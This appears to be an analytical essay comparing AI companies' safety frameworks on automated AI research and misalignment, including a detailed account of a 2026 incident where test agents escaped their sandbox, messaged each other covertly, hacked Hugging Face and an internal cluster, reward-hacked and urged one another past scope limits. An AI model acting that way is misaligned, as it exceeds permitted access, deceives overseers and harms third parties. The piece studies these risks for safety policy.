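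OpenAI's strongest ground for removing persuasion is probably its second criterion, that tests must closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can now measure persuasion precisely, but they can't convert a five-point lead over a champion debater into deaths or economic damage. That is a reason not to set a threshold that blocks a release, but it doesn't rule out testing models and publishing the results. OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, and it has not explained why it didn't.

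## Automated AI research

All three companies set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI calls its category "AI Self-improvement". Anthropic calls its threshold "Automated R&D in key domains", and Google has two critical capability levels (CCLs) for machine learning research, one for acceleration and one for automation.

Automated AI research could cause harm indirectly through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps to build a better one. Dangerous abilities in biology or hacking could then arrive faster than a company can test for them or prepare safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats in its table develop very quickly.

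### Where the thresholds came from

OpenAI's category was originally part of Model Autonomy, a broader category in the beta version of its framework. It is the only part of Model Autonomy that kept its thresholds in 2025. Google's framework has included thresholds for machine learning research since its first version, and Google now groups them in the same domain as misalignment.

Anthropic added its threshold in October 2024 because rapid and unpredictable advances in AI might outpace the company's ability to evaluate the risks, and because a model that could automate AI research might soon be able to automate research in other fields.

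The lower of the two levels Anthropic created in March 2025, AI R&D-4, covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It soon became hard to tell whether a model had reached this level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher.

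Anthropic went back to a single threshold for automated AI research in its 2026 rewrite, and the replacement test now covers its whole research staff. A model that could do a junior researcher's job but not a senior one's would have crossed the earlier AI R&D-4 threshold but would not meet the current replacement test. Anthropic's new misalignment threshold might well apply to it.

### Replacing staff, helping staff, or speeding up progress

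A company can ask whether a model could replace its researchers, how much the model helps them, or whether AI progress has sped up. The three companies combine these measures differently.

| Threshold | What the company measures | Level required | Comparison | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Help to researchers | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | None |
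| OpenAI Critical, ability | Ability to do research | A superhuman AI research scientist | Human scientists | None |
| OpenAI Critical, pace | Observed progress | A new generation of model in one-fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 | None |
| Anthropic, replacement | Ability to replace staff | All of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers | Its current staff | Within a factor of 5 |
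| Anthropic, pace | Observed or expected progress | Double the rate, plausibly because of automation | The rate expected without AI's help, and the fastest sustained before it | None |
| Google, automation | Ability to replace staff | Any team at Google that works on improving AI capabilities | Its current staff | Approximately comparable |
| Google, acceleration | Observed progress | Substantially faster AI progress through use of the model | Historical rates | None |

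A model has to meet only one of two conditions to reach OpenAI's Critical level or cross Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's conditions are ability and pace, and Anthropic's are replacement and pace.

The cost limits can affect whether a threshold is crossed. Suppose models could do all the work of a company's researchers, but the computing would cost four times as much as the researchers. That is within Anthropic's factor of 5, but few people would call it "comparable", so Google's automation level would probably not be crossed. Anthropic does not explain why it chose 5. A generous limit does give early warning, since a fivefold gap closes in a little over two years if the cost of running the models halves every year.

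The scope of Google's automation level is also ambiguous. "Any team" could mean that automating one team is enough, or that the model must be able to automate whichever team Google picks. On the first interpretation, Google's level could be much easier to reach than Anthropic's, despite the tighter cost limit.

It is hard to establish how much a model helps researchers by asking them. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Over the same period, Anthropic's models improved at only about 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the replies as very weak evidence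 because employees had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. OpenAI's High threshold depends on an estimate of this kind, though OpenAI could use a more careful method than a poll.

Measuring progress avoids that problem, but a company that waits for test scores may learn of an acceleration long after it began, because researchers do the work that leads to a better model months before anyone can test the model.

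### What a doubled rate of progress means

Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with gains from more efficient algorithms. In its example, a company triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective scaleup of 3 × 3 = 9. At double that rate, the company would make two years of progress in one. Because the gains multiply, its effective scaleup for the year would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

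AI can help to find better algorithms, but it can't quickly build more chip factories. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of algorithmic progress in one year. In this example, the company must therefore triple its rate of algorithmic progress to double its overall rate. If experiments also need scarce chips, researchers would probably have to become more than three times as productive to double the overall rate.

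OpenAI's pace condition is far more demanding. It requires progress in one-fifth of the time, which is five times the rate. If gains are ninefold per year, fitting five years of them into one year would be a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. This is only a rough indication of how far apart the two thresholds are, because OpenAI counts model generations, not effective scale.

### Why Anthropic revised its threshold twice

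In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress, not productivity, and stopped comparing progress with the years 2018 to 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold at double the rate of progress the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to its research. Anthropic has to estimate the expected rate, which can't be observed because its researchers use AI.

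Under the new comparison, a developer could meet version 3.1's condition on pace without progressing any faster than before. Suppose a developer used to achieve a ninefold gain every year, but good ideas are getting harder to find, and without AI it would now achieve only a threefold gain. With AI, it still achieves ninefold. Two years at threefold also make ninefold, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it.

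Anthropic decided that such a developer should not count as having crossed the threshold. In the change log for version 3.4, it explains that progress might well continue at the same speed if other factors keep slowing the work as much as AI speeds it up. It says the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Since July, progress must therefore also be double the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. The developer in the example would now need an 81-fold gain. In April, it was enough that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but Anthropic now requires this to seem likely.

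The revision fits Anthropic's stated aim, but it does not cover a situation that may still be dangerous. The developer in the example owes half of its progress to AI, so its staff may already struggle to check all the work. If the slowdown ended, for instance because many new chips arrived, progress could jump to double the old rate almost immediately. Anthropic says it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, but version 3.4 does not include any.

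### A developer at 2.5 times its old rate

A hypothetical case shows how differently the thresholds work. A developer progresses at 2.5 times its 2024 rate, which was also the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much. If its yearly gains used to be ninefold, they are now 243-fold (9^2.5).

The table shows how all three companies' thresholds apply to this developer. In the first column, nobody knows why progress sped up. In the second, AI accounts for the whole increase. In the third, the developer also bought many more chips, and without AI it would have progressed at 1.5 times the old rate.

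| Threshold | Cause unknown | AI accounts for everything | 1.5 times the old rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Undetermined | Probably crossed | Undetermined |
| OpenAI Critical, ability | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| OpenAI Critical, pace | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Anthropic, replacement | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Anthropic, pace | Undetermined | Crossed, if still greater acceleration seems likely | Not crossed |
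| Google, automation | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Google, acceleration | Undetermined | Crossed, on an ordinary reading of "substantially" | Undetermined |

The figure of 2.5 is only enough to determine whether this developer meets OpenAI's pace condition. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how long a new generation would take at Critical, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. At 2.5 times the 2024 pace, this developer needs eight weeks, so it does not meet the condition.

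The other verdicts on pace depend on how much of the speedup AI caused. If the developer would have reached 1.5 times the old rate without AI, AI has raised its pace by a factor of about 1.7 (2.5 ÷ 1.5), which is below the factor of 2 that Anthropic requires. Google's current wording has no number, but version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling as an example of a substantial acceleration. This suggests that a factor of 2.5 would qualify if AI was responsible for all of it, while 1.7 is a matter of judgement.

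If AI accounts for the whole 2.5-fold increase in the pace of progress, it has probably crossed OpenAI's High threshold, because one good assistant per researcher would be unlikely to speed up overall progress that much, especially with no extra chips. But the pace of progress is weak evidence of whether a model could replace the staff, since a company may speed up greatly with AI assistants and still depend on people to choose the problems and notice mistakes.

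Anthropic would also decide earlier than the others that its threshold had been crossed, because it can count expected progress, perhaps while the actual rate is still 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one. Google's acceleration level describes a speed-up that has already happened, and OpenAI's pace condition has to hold for several months.

### Anthropic's evidence during 2026

Anthropic faced the question of causes well before November. When the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed capabilities rising faster than the previous trend, Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, recounts that the company had interviewed the people who made the advances and found that they had received little help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct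 evidence, but conceded that they were also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model was about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5 and not close to substituting for the company's researchers.

The August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR, which read an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public report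 "overall understates the level of acceleration".

METR's broader assessment in November used scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. It estimated that the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of this to AI, though with much uncertainty.

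*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in the assessment.

METR's central figures do not quite support that conclusion. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18. The actual rate is about 1.6 times that (1.9 ÷ 1.18), short of double. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives just over 2. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. It added that the index may exaggerate the gains because it covers tasks that are easy to check. But METR said its estimate could also be too low, because automating more of the research might speed progress up further.

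Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published material. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and Infobae reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

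### The determination of 10 November 2026

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors. It was about to sell shares to the public for the first time and had filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
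- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened in the past. It said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that the determination did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

In the last version, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

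Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated one day before the determination. In the card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff, or that using the model internally doubled the company's rate of progress.

The two findings are compatible because the card covers what one model does for research at Anthropic now, while the filing covers the whole company's rate of progress, including what Anthropic expects from models it has not yet released. Since the policy applies where Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling, the company can meet the threshold even if every model it has tested falls short.

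Anthropic also had more advanced models than the one described in the card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that METR's estimate of 1.9 refers to a later internal model. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. He thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the released model to keep it below the threshold, but he offers no direct evidence.

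He also disputes the card's finding. The card estimates the acceleration at a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits of the trend gave 2 or more. He argues that these numbers don't let Anthropic rule out a doubling, so it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold. That would be a sensible rule for a safety policy, but Anthropic's current policy does not contain it. Under that policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it has been, and the text does not specify how sure the company must be. A factor of 2 would also not be enough by itself, because automation must plausibly account for much of the acceleration and even greater acceleration must seem likely.

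METR agreed with the card on replacement. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate all of Anthropic's AI research, although the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

The determination's weakness is that outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that the redactions prevented it from discussing. However, Anthropic had a commercial reason not to announce this shortly before selling its shares, so it is less likely to have exaggerated. But it might also have had a legal reason to err on the side of disclosure, since investors can complain if a company plays down a known risk.

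### What followed

Meeting the threshold had less definite immediate consequences than the press suggested. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian report, described the threshold as activating security protocols. For this threshold, Anthropic's policy lists plans to pursue ambitious research on security, log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for signs of sabotage, and assess its models' behaviour systematically. But the company had already turned some of these plans into goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it describes such goals as "not hard commitments". In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

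The policy is firmer about outside review. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must have at least one external party review the full version and publish its comments. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The November determination was about expected progress and named no model, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

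Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead may apply sooner, because it also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop". But Anthropic may find it hard to establish that it is in the lead.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already barred newly trained models that advance the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He also said that no safety incident had prompted the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model. Freedom Bunker does not connect the delay or the 14-day limit to the determination.

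A waiting period does not require measuring acceleration or finding its cause, so it avoids most of the difficulties with the thresholds. But its effect depends on its length. The hypothetical developer working at 2.5 times its old rate needs 56 days for each generation. With a 14-day wait, each new model could still spend 42 days helping to build its successor, while with a 60-day wait, the successor would be finished before the model was allowed to help.

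## Autonomy, misalignment and loss of control

A company that hands its research to AI models relies on them to do what it intends. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all plan for the possibility that a model won't, but they disagree about which category this risk belongs in. It is hard to categorize partly because it combines autonomy with misalignment. Together, these could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

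### From escape to sabotage

The first version of each framework had a threshold that a model would reach if it could survive and copy itself without human help. The companies were then worried about a model escaping, but all three have since turned most of their attention to a model that stays inside the company and works against it.

Anthropic's original threshold for self-copying was partly a placeholder. Anthropic explains in its change log that it wanted some limit in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had concluded that self-copying, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, so it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint. By May 2025 it was describing a different danger, that models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher might carry out "autonomous internal sabotage". In February 2026 it dropped the checkpoint and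 introduced its present threshold, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings".

In February 2025, Google replaced its autonomy category with thresholds for deceptive alignment. These concerned instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had expanded the framework to address misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Misalignment was still an "exploratory" category then. In April 2026, Google combined it with machine learning research and set out how it would decide whether the risk was acceptable.

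The combined category has two tiers. The lower tier is a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness, where Google thinks misalignment risks may begin to arise. The upper tier is the two critical capability levels (CCLs) for automated research, where it thinks those risks may become severe. There is no CCL for misalignment by itself, so a very stealthy model that was poor at AI research would stay in the lower tier, no matter how important its work was.

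When OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category in 2025, it kept thresholds only for self-improvement, because it saw a distinct danger in AI progress that accelerates too fast to follow, and because it tests for that ability separately. Of its five Research Categories, all but nuclear and radiological weapons concern autonomy or misalignment:

| Research Category | What OpenAI studies | Potential response |
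|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a High-level threat, such as a cyber attack, without human direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests from how the model performs in real conditions | Find a test method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability |
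| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that add up to severe harm | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it, or sabotaging safeguards over time | Require safeguards that withstand this behaviour, for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |

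OpenAI's replication category is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only harm that a model causes without using abilities from the Tracked Categories. A model that broke into other people's servers to copy itself would therefore mostly be a cybersecurity problem. A model that rented servers with money from fraud would fit the replication category better, but a model that could do this undetected would probably also have some abilities from the Tracked Categories.

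### Ability, tendency and access

A misuse threshold describes what a model can help a person do, and a company with millions of users can assume that some of them intend harm. A misaligned model could cause harm without such a user. The risk depends on how often the model acts against its instructions and what systems it can access when it does. The same model could be harmless when it answers homework questions and dangerous when it edits the code that trains its successor.

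Rare tendencies are hard to detect in tests. Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful, unauthorised step once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of finding no such step. If the company then gave the model a million tasks a month, it should expect about 100 harmful steps each month. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which a deceptive model might not do.

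The companies deal with ability, tendency and access at different points:

| Threshold or category | Ability | Tendency | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Part of the threshold | Part of the later argument that the model is safe | Part of the threshold, along with reliance |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness TCL | Part of the threshold | Part of the later risk assessment | Part of the later risk assessment |
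| OpenAI, Undermining Safeguards | Part of the definition | Part of the definition | Considered when OpenAI chooses safeguards |

Anthropic's threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. These features must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold concerns what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal", deliberately or by accident, so it can apply even if Anthropic hasn't found that a model has any harmful tendency.

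Anthropic thinks the threshold is currently most relevant to AI systems that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a system might manipulate how the company trains its successors, or the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. Later the threshold may also apply to systems used in governments. Because the definition includes reliance and access, a company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model a more sensitive job, and go back below it by taking that job away. Changing a model's job would not move it across a biological threshold that depends only on what the model knows.

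Once a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic wants the developer to argue that the model will not carry out such sabotage. At first the developer may argue that the model isn't capable enough. As that becomes harder to maintain, the developer will probably need to restrict what the model can reach, review its code, monitor it, and show that it doesn't tend to deceive people. The argument depends heavily on monitoring because Anthropic equates irreversible sabotage in most cases with sabotage that nobody notices. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because future models may be increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

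Google's TCL covers situational awareness, which is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting a model is running in, and stealth, which is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the TCL if its instrumental reasoning gives it enough of both abilities that Google "cannot rule out" that, without additional safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

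Under this wording, inconclusive test results are enough for a model to reach the stealth TCL. Google's misuse thresholds, by contrast, require that a model's help would add to the expected harm or create a material risk, so inconclusive results leave open whether the model has reached them. The looser test makes sense for stealth, because the model may be concealing the evidence. But a model that reaches the stealth TCL only has to go through a risk assessment, and Google can accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the necessary tendencies, which are harder to measure than abilities.

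If Google decides that the risk from internal use is unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). Google applies this process to high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security systems and automating AI research.

### OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI ties its misalignment safeguards to dangerous abilities, apparently assuming that a misaligned model needs at least one such ability to cause severe harm. At the High level, it firmly requires these safeguards only for cyber abilities, because a model that can hack and also act autonomously for long periods might bypass monitoring and sandboxes (the isolated computers it runs on). OpenAI might then lose its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks".

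The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this close connection to cyber. It says in its footnotes that long-range autonomy could be a second trigger, but that it is unclear whether OpenAI will measure that ability at all.

OpenAI's text supports the criticism, at least for firm requirements at the High level. It requires security controls and safeguards against misuse for a model that is High in biology, but only security controls for one that is High in self-improvement. Yet the second model would do the work of a research engineer inside the company and have unusually good opportunities for sabotage. The commentary tentatively suggests that internal use of such a model should trigger misalignment safeguards too. Anthropic wrote its threshold for roughly this situation.

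Other parts of the framework address misalignment more broadly. For models at or near Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI says its approach must withstand both malicious people and misalignment. An appendix gives examples of misalignment safeguards for High models in "any of our Tracked Categories". In its general procedure for choosing safeguards, OpenAI identifies every plausible way a release could lead to severe harm, and it names a misaligned model as one of the main ways. If a High model in biology could plausibly run a laboratory against its operators' wishes, OpenAI would have to address that under this procedure.

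Given these passages, the criticism is too strong for the document as a whole. But they leave OpenAI more discretion than its firm requirements do, because OpenAI decides which routes to harm are plausible. The examples in the appendix are explicitly illustrative, and OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard.

A second weakness also affects cyber. OpenAI may treat a route to harm as covered if it can support just one of five claims, such as that the model follows instructions reliably or that overseers would catch misbehavior. OpenAI suggests that a lack of significant alignment failures in past use could count as evidence. The commentary objects that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none appears in testing. Another test OpenAI proposes avoids much of this problem. Testers would train a hostile agent and check whether the monitors detect it, so the result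 wouldn't depend on whether the real model misbehaved during the test.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI loosened the connection to cyber in practice by requiring monitoring of all models at least as capable as Sol. According to OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

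Under the protections OpenAI described in November, a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. These rules answer much of the criticism, but they are not part of version 2, so OpenAI can change them without revising its framework.

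### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The incident mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. It ran them as agents, separate instances of a model that each work on a task with software tools. The agents were supposed to work independently and without internet access.

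OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. They exploited flaws in a shared internal service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Some of them then looked for solutions to their tests on other companies' systems. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, and obtained limited private data and login credentials. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face breach. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

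In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were just completing a task and may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. According to OpenAI's later account, however, some agents noted in their reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task. One held back for that reason, but another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

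OpenAI found four patterns of misalignment behind the incident:

- Reward hacking, or getting a high score in an unintended way. The agents were looking for answers online.
- Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.
- Unauthorised communication between agents working on different tasks.
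- Adoption of goals from other agents. Some stopped working on their own task and collected access and credentials for the group.

Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. In many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed, from material they had read online, that the test would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

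Training also contributed to the incident. Attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the tests.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The account of the earlier training and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's investigation, which the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had also breached real-world systems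 during tests.

### How each framework would classify it

The frameworks give different results for the same incident, partly because each separates the models' hacking ability from their behaviour in a different way.

| Framework | Hacking ability | Behaviour | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2 | Cyber, probably at least High | Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards, both Research Categories | Whether a test counts as large-scale internal use |
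| Google 3.1 | Cyber CCL, if misuse of the ability would add severe harm | Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Whether a test counts as high-risk internal use |
| Anthropic 3.4 | No threshold | Relevant to the misalignment threshold, but probably below it | Whether access that a model gains by breaking in counts |

In OpenAI's framework, the agents' ability to find and exploit flaws in working systems fits the High cyber threshold. The agents also carried out a long attack without human direction and got around their restrictions, which fits two of the Research Categories. Sandbagging might be a third, because OpenAI defines it as any large difference between a model's performance in tests and in real conditions. The word usually refers to a model hiding its abilities, but cheating to get a better score also makes a test invalid.

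Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a model. No threat actor was involved in this incident, so it belongs under misalignment, even if it also revealed a dangerous level of hacking skill. The agents discovered details of the system they were running in and got around basic oversight, so it is hard to see how Google could have ruled out a threat to human control.

Anthropic's threshold fits the incident less well. It requires extensive access, heavy reliance on the model, and sabotage that could make a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. The agents arguably met the access condition, since they ended up with extensive access even though OpenAI had tried to keep the research model away from anything sensitive. But OpenAI was testing the model, not relying on it. Anthropic would presumably treat such an incident as important evidence about a model's tendencies,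 but it could consistently report that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The incident happened while OpenAI was training and testing models that nobody yet used for ordinary work, so none of the three companies' frameworks would clearly have required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI requires them for High cyber models before large-scale internal use, Google DeepMind requires them before release and high-risk internal use, and Anthropic's threshold assumes that people already depend on the system.

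### What a cyber label would leave out

OpenAI's first response shows what can happen when a company handles misalignment only as a security problem. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had created a new board and regained access to the internet by different means.

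In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know the board existed or understand how significant the communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The team fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for more.

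The tendency also appeared in work unrelated to hacking tests. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. It exploited an unknown flaw in the testing system, copied the original into its answer, and received a high reward. An assessment of cyber risk might record the flaw and the skill involved, but it would be less likely to lead anyone to ask whether the model also cheats when it summarises research or checks another model's safety.

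Testing one agent alone can also lead a company to underestimate what a cooperating group can achieve. The agents in OpenAI's tests divided up the work, shared discoveries and pooled computing power, even though OpenAI had meant to keep the tests separate.

Many cyber safeguards, such as vetting customers and refusing suspicious requests, would have been irrelevant because they protect against malicious users, and the agents were working on tasks that OpenAI itself had set. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

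Hacking skill was still essential to what happened. A model with the same tendencies but little technical ability would probably have cheated in some minor way and stayed in its sandbox. OpenAI was therefore right in 2025 to single out cyber as the ability that threatens its other safeguards. But it was a mistake to make the firm requirement depend on internal use, because a model in training can have the same skills and fewer safeguards.

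### A separate category, a merged one, or neither

Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems, which is useful because it requires someone at the company to look for the risk, whatever else the model can do, and report on it regularly. At OpenAI, different people saw parts of the problem between May and July, but nobody put them together in time. A separate category might have made one team responsible for doing that, though better communication between the existing teams could also have worked.

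The usual objection, that nobody can measure misalignment well enough, is a serious problem for a threshold based on a model's tendencies, since a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. It is less serious for a threshold based on reliance and access, because a company can list which systems a model can reach, how much of the company's code it writes, and how often a person checks the work. Anthropic's wording, such as "highly relied on", is vague, but the relevant facts are fairly easy to collect. The main danger is that a company will count only the access it has granted. Before July, for example, such a list would have shown OpenAI's research model as having no internet access.

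The case for Google's combined category of misalignment and automated research is different. A misaligned model could probably do the most lasting damage at an AI company, where it could influence every later model. The two risks also share many safeguards. For automated research, Anthropic recommends similar measures to those for misaligned systems, but "to a greater degree", because AI may by then be producing much of the evidence about its own safety. If the same staff assessed the same models separately for each risk, they could waste effort or miss the connection between the risks.

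But misalignment can be dangerous well before a model automates research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and the attack didn't depend on whether they could replace OpenAI's researchers. The merger also means Google treats misalignment as potentially severe only when a model is very good at AI research. A model that managed a country's power grid and concealed some of its actions could cause severe harm without that ability. Google's lower tier would cover such a model, but Google would need only a risk assessment, not the safety case it requires at a CCL. Anthropic avoids this problem by keeping two thresholds and connecting them through their safeguards, though this creates some overlap.

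Others would treat misalignment as relevant to every risk category. The strongest support for this view is that tendencies learned in one kind of task can appear in another. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when models generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. If a model's habits carry over between tasks, it makes little sense for a company to require safeguards in cyber but omit them in biology. General rules also apply before anyone has decided which category a model is dangerous in, and OpenAI needed them at that stage in July.

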